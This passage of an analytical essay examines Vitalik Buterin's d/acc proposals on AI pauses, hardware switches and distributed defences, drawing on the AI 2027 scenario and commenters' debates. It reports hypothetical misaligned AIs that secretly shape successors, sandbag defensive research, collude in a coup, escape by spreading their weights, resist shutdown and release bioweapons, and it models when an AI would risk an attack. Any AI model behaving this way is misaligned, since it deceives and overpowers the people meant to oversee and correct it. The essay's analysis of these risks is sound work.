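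Aschenbrenner's plan, unlike Buterin's, at least includes a way to make a rival agree. The country with the most new hardware would also lose the most from equal limits. But a country that expects others to dictate terms to it has a strong reason to speed up, steal or sabotage before they can. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one side alone does not work, and looks for ways each side could check on the other.

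The American public might accept a joint slowdown. josefely cites an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. This is better evidence than the polls of Buterin's own followers, though people who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want to switch it off.

### Who would pay for the defences?

A pause only helps if people use the time well. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin complains that profit alone is a poor guide. Two days after he published it, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) asked in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* how markets should change, and observed that Buterin doesn't really say. Safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen's example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the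 value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit.

Buterin's 2025 essay offers a partial answer. Liability would make insecurity expensive, and "deep funding" would direct money to useful open-source projects. People are bad at judging how much a project is worth to humanity. Participants in a well-known study offered roughly $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. In deep funding, jurors therefore answer easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. AI models compete to fill in the comparisons jurors haven't made, and the system favours the combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers. This could divide a fund sensibly, but somebody still has to put money into it, and soon if timelines are short.

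Without better incentives, d/acc has to rely on social pressure. That pressure can be too weak even in the short term, when an engineer can earn far more by making AI stronger than by making hospitals harder to hack. This weakness matters even if superintelligence is a few years away and the pressure doesn't need to last for generations.

Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the main long-term problem of how to avoid discovering them. A superintelligence that ran on a laptop might well be one, and Buterin estimates that it would arrive about five years after the first superintelligence.

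### How much time is left?

People still disagree widely about timelines. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI of 2026, which is proving the Riemann hypothesis. He writes that some people expect a change on the scale of the industrial revolution or the internet, while others think a superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. He has only medium confidence in his own views.

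In his July 2025 reply to the scenario *AI 2027*, Buterin cited an estimate that the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months. The research group METR had published it earlier that year. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, a model that could do 20-hour tasks would take three doublings, or 21 months, to reach a working month of about 160 hours. If the doubling time were half as long, it would take ten and a half months.

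METR's tasks are mostly software, and a model that can do a month of programming is not necessarily close to superintelligence. Faster AI can also speed up defensive work, as Buterin pointed out in 2025. That helps most with writing secure code and much less with ventilating buildings or replacing the world's stock of chips, so a shorter timeline would do the most harm to measures that need new hardware.

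Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, has published a second essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay lists five things that AI legislation should include and describes steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Unlike a hardware switch, voluntary steps can start before anyone replaces any chips, but they depend on a company to judge itself honestly and stop when it should.

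Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any plan for living with superintelligence is good enough. Every plan he knows of either hands control to AIs or is at least as doomed as doing so, except not building superintelligence.

### Does Buterin still want a switch?

In December 2025, Buterin responded to US senator Bernie Sanders's call for a halt to building large AI data centres. He said it would be better to develop a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute (Basu, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*). He also wanted any limits to distinguish very large data centres from smaller ones.

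Buterin's reported remarks in 2026 support delay but are less clear about how to achieve it. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, he debated Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc leader who uses the name Beff Jezos. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) is a rebroadcast from April. According to a brief report by Coinlive, Buterin said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile and a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable, but questioned whether humanity could choose the slower path. This doubt is serious because his emergency plan needs three international bodies and every major chipmaker to cooperate.

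He is also wary of the people who campaign for restrictions. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, cryptocurrency that unexpectedly brought in about $500 million. Particle News reports that he no longer feels closely aligned with the institute, because it turned from research to political advocacy. He fears that such well-funded lobbying could lead to a ban on open-source AI and entrench one favoured provider.

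His essay of November 2026 mainly attacks a plan to gain time by racing. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticized SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which urges employees of reckless AI companies to resign and tell the world why. As Buterin describes Alexander's "plan C", the companies that care most about safety would get as far ahead as possible, pause together just before AI became truly dangerous, and work on making it safe until their rivals had almost caught up. A company six months ahead would thus have at most six months for this work. Buterin objects, much as he did to Aschenbrenner, that every group believes it is the good one, so the plan works equally well as an excuse for people he would not trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls plan A and does not rank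 below plan C.

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes Buterin's alternative as a combination of open models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) adds a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's trained parameters between several jurisdictions so that no organization could easily control them all. Neither article mentions a hardware switch or says he has abandoned the idea. Both the sandbox and the switch would require several parties to agree before a dangerous machine could run, but the sandbox would restrain only the projects that joined, while the switch could also stop a competitor that refused.

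## Can many separate defences hold against the strongest AI?

If a competitor refuses every restraint and builds a dangerous superintelligence, everyone else will depend on whatever defences they already have. Buterin gave his most detailed reasons for thinking these could work in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), a reply to a scenario by a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

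In the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI secretly designs its successor to serve the AI's own goals. By mid-2030 a later AI, Consensus-1, controls the world and finds the remaining humans in its way. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

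Buterin expects superintelligence later than 2027, but he sets the dates aside and disputes the scenario's final step, in which the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. By 2029, the same fictional world has cures for cancer and ageing, and can upload human minds to computers. Buterin thinks that world would also be much better at stopping disease. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

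### Disease

Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would clean indoor air. Tests running in the background would tell people within hours that they had caught something. Other sensors would look for unknown viruses. PCR tests cannot find these because the tests only detect known genetic sequences. Buterin would also strengthen people's immune systems. Humans evolved when there were about 8 million of them, living mostly outdoors, so he expects some easy improvements for crowded modern life.

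He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3 and better immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). Measles has an R0 of about 15, which means one patient infects about 15 people on average when nobody is immune. Dividing 15 by 18 gives 0.83, so each case would lead to fewer than one new case on average and an outbreak would die out.

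| Situation | Reduction in spread | New measles cases per case |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 15 |
| All three measures, for everyone | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Low end of Buterin's overall estimate | 10-fold | 1.5 |
| Tests miss the infection | 6-fold | 2.5 |
| All three measures, for half the population | 1.9-fold | 7.9 |

Buterin puts the total reduction at "perhaps 10-20x" and says this would stop even measles, but a 10x reduction would not. Multiplying the factors assumes each measure works as well when the others are in place. If filters and quarantine mostly prevented the same infections, the total reduction would be less than 18x.

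Coverage matters even more. If half the population had no protection and mixed freely with the other half, measles would spread about as fast as if half the people were immune and the rest did nothing. Stopping measles would take about 99% coverage, while a disease with an R0 of 3 would need about 71%. Rich countries could protect themselves quite well against many natural diseases and still leave most of the world for an AI to infect.

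An intelligent attacker would also look for gaps. Viliam, a commenter on LessWrong, suggested that an AI could sell the world filters that stop every virus except the one it planned to release. Buterin admits that his measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). He claims only that a quick, complete victory for the AI is unlikely. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, largely accepts this. He and his co-authors kept their scenario simple partly to save words, and he has a gut feeling that real events would be messier. He still thinks humanity would probably lose.

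### Hacking

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He argues that an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would have a large advantage for a while. But if everybody had one, developers could run it on every program before release, leaving few bugs for attackers to find. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates that an AI research tool compiled. The chart assumes top-quality security methods, which many developers do not use.

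Buterin expects some bugs to survive because people's intentions are hard to specify and because people will prefer more features to safer code where security is not critical. He thinks neither problem applies to whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive". That seems too simple, because a machine that doses hospital patients keeps people alive, and its designers would find it very hard to write down what they intend for every unusual patient.

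Buterin also argues from the scenario's own assumptions. OpenBrain eventually has 100 million superintelligent copies of its AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they cannot write code without such flaws, he says, superintelligence is much weaker than Kokotajlo's group imagines. This is a good argument that secure code is possible, but in the scenario those copies work for the attacker.

After a flaw is found, Buterin's endgame also needs people to write a repair and install it on machines already in use. Another AI can find the same flaw in the meantime.

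### Persuasion

An AI might not need to break into anything if it could persuade people that defending themselves was unnecessary or even criminal. Buterin has two remedies. One is a less uniform internet, which he thinks is slowly emerging as people leave Twitter for smaller communities. The other is a personal AI that runs on its owner's device and is loyal to its owner, who would then face a superintelligent persuader with help from an AI that was only slightly less intelligent. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on a user's phone for suspicious links and rumours. In the short time that the scenario allows, he would settle for giving personal AIs to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

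Wei Dai, whose argument about economies of scale is already a problem for d/acc, argues that such an analyst may be harder to build than a persuader. A manipulative AI can easily check whether its target has adopted an opinion or started behaving as the AI's owner wants, then learn from the result and try again. A protective AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. It could block all contact with other people and their AIs, but its owner would then lose the discussions through which people improve their values.

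Dai's asymmetry is weaker where facts can settle the question. An app can check whether a web address belongs to a bank, and its developer can measure how often the app is right. Fact-checking is less help in deciding whether to trust OpenBrain's AI with the army, because a persuader could use true statements and sensible arguments. The Taiwanese app is therefore encouraging about scams, but it is weak evidence about defences against the kind of persuasion that matters most in *AI 2027*.

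Yudkowsky, who said he had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that anyone would build defences in time. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one before it was needed. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. These examples show that people often neglect protection, but they sometimes pay for it early, as Balvi did by funding air filtration.

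Other money is available, but not much. Liron Shapira, who has discussed d/acc with Buterin on the podcast *Doom Debates*, told listeners in April 2026 about a fund giving away $20 million to $40 million that year. One part of the fund supports work to avoid concentrations of authority, according to the episode notes on Play Podcasts, and Shapira expected that part to appeal to people who had heard Buterin's episode. The whole fund could pay for useful research and prototypes, but not for sensors and filters in the world's buildings.

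### Who would build the defences?

Buterin says his defences would save more than a small community of hobbyists only if three conditions hold. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without being controlled by Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition is uncertain, because governments could get lazy and all depend on Palantir, an American software company, or they could combine local systems with open-source technology.

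Kokotajlo thinks these conditions would fail together. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies buy, join or crush their competitors, so almost every invention comes from AIs working towards the same misaligned goals. Nobody independent would have an AI good enough to design the filters or the analyst. The Chinese company's AI would be misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust it anyway. Even if France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still have to defeat a robot army from the world's two largest economies.

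Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that the AIs would not have to refuse openly. If a defence could block their takeover, they could produce a poor version of it or not invent it at all. He also doubted that having more companies would help much, because even thousands of them would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs might share faults. This is a serious problem for polytheistic AI, because the AIs could all be of one kind even if they had many owners.

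Tom Davidson thought such sabotage would be risky for the AIs. OpenBrain's employees do not want to die, so they could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for another 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the employees could treat this as evidence of misalignment and train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what such an omission means. He said OpenAI does not fund every reform that might prevent it from gaining too much power, yet the public does not conclude that it is evil. An AI could likewise pay for many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

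Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison understated how much power a company's staff have over their own AI. If all of OpenBrain supported d/acc and carried out Davidson's test, he expected a substantial effect. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be different, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and worried about China instead, with only a few junior employees suspicious. Davidson's test takes few enough resources that any AI company could try it now, and the results would be informative even if the AI were innocent. The test works less well as AIs improve, because human experts would eventually be unable to recognize the best defence, let alone suggest it.

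Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how far a defender could safely lag behind the leader. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too much during very rapid progress, and said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected aligning it to add more than three months. Davidson answered that building factories and armies takes years, so a six-month delay seemed fine. If he is right, having several companies is valuable even if only one solves alignment.

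Finnveden also warned that if all the leading AIs were misaligned, they could overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people and report the others. He argued that humans could offer a reward through courts and contracts, whereas AIs planning an illegal coup would have little reason to believe one another's promises. Finnveden liked the idea of offering deals but doubted that people would credibly promise enough. He also expected that once AIs passed some level of ability, humans could not judge which one was telling the truth. Davidson came to accept that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not.

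### Would an uncertain attack still be worth it?

Buterin argues that defences could deter an AI in a powerful position even if they couldn't win a war, because it might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly. Whether it would take the risk depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it values complete control at 100, its present position at 50 and a failed attack at zero. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. If it expects competitors to overtake it soon, leaving it with a position worth 5, it should attack at anything above 5%. Good defences would therefore deter an AI that expects to keep its position much more easily than one that expects to lose it.

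Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, showing who builds the defences, when, and how they stop AIs that leaders already trust. He predicted that Buterin would run into difficulties writing it. Buterin did not reply in that discussion, but a reader published a "Vitalik-inspired" version, *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, which suggests that people may underestimate humans.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's own AI Futures Project, is set in a world closer to the one Buterin describes. Two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. The misaligned Agent-4 escapes and joins forces with a misaligned Chinese AI, as Finnveden feared. They prepare biological weapons, but they estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10% and expect Elara-3, an aligned American AI, to overtake them. After failing to provoke a world war,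 they offer a deal under which humanity keeps Earth and Elara-3 gets a quarter of the rest of the universe to manage for the United States and its allies.

Deterrence barely works in this story, and people lose three-quarters of space. The story cannot show how likely any of this is. Its author, Steven, says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and Kokotajlo found the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". Besides changing the competitors' positions, Steven had Agent-4 resist being shut down, made alignment slightly easier and had the US government react somewhat more competently, so closer competition alone does not explain why humanity survives.

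### Are the competitors keeping up?

Buterin concludes that people should be less hostile to open-weight models. He thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everybody else, so spreading the technology helps maintain a balance. But he does not think that releasing a model openly makes it good to push the frontier faster. Kokotajlo agreed that blanket hostility to open source becomes riskier if defence can work.

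The leading companies may be closer together than *AI 2027* assumed. Its scenario put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but at the start of 2026 the AI Futures Project observed that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead. That is encouraging for Buterin, but those companies don't have to share their best models, so a hospital or a small country could still be far behind all of them.

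Comparing public models can also make a race look closer than it is. In *AI 2027*, several rival models, including an open-weight one, catch up with OpenBrain's public AI while the company is already using a better one internally. America's allies later discover that they have seen only obsolete models. If a secret model were six months ahead of the best public model, an open model three months behind the public one would be nine months behind the secret one. The gap could matter more as AI speeds up research. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a competitor three months behind would be behind by thirty months of progress at the ordinary rate.

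Sharing a model can also spread the danger. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 arranges for its weights to appear all over the internet. More than a dozen governments that fear American dominance start using it, and many countries put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. They believe they are becoming independent, but they have handed their defences to the same misaligned AI. Buterin's case for open models is therefore much stronger when people can check a model's goals, or at least choose among models with different origins.

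### Sheep, wolves and the hegemon

Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Finding every threat requires surveillance, and a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Air filters and secure software would be less useful to an attacker who took them over.

Kokotajlo would also choose armour where it works, but sometimes it isn't available. Societies catch murderers because they can't feasibly give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. He thinks superintelligence is another such case. Less powerful AIs might safely be misaligned, but the most powerful ones must not be. His comparison is persuasive about the limits of armour, but police can catch murderers because they are usually stronger than the people they hunt. Nobody would have that advantage over the world's strongest AI, so people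 would have to prevent a misaligned one from being built.

Kokotajlo does not want a single AI to do this job. Buterin warns against assuming that the only way forward is to build one AI hegemon, make sure it is aligned and help it win the race. He argues that if that AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist it, and that its probable ties to the military would make it harder to align. Kokotajlo replied, "I agree here!"

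He would instead have countries govern the development of advanced AI together. He said this would create a hegemon only in roughly the sense that the United Nations Security Council is, and could work even if attack generally beats defence. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, objected that each of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto its resolutions. The veto makes the Council less threatening as a world ruler, but it would let either of the two leading AI powers block restrictions on its own companies.
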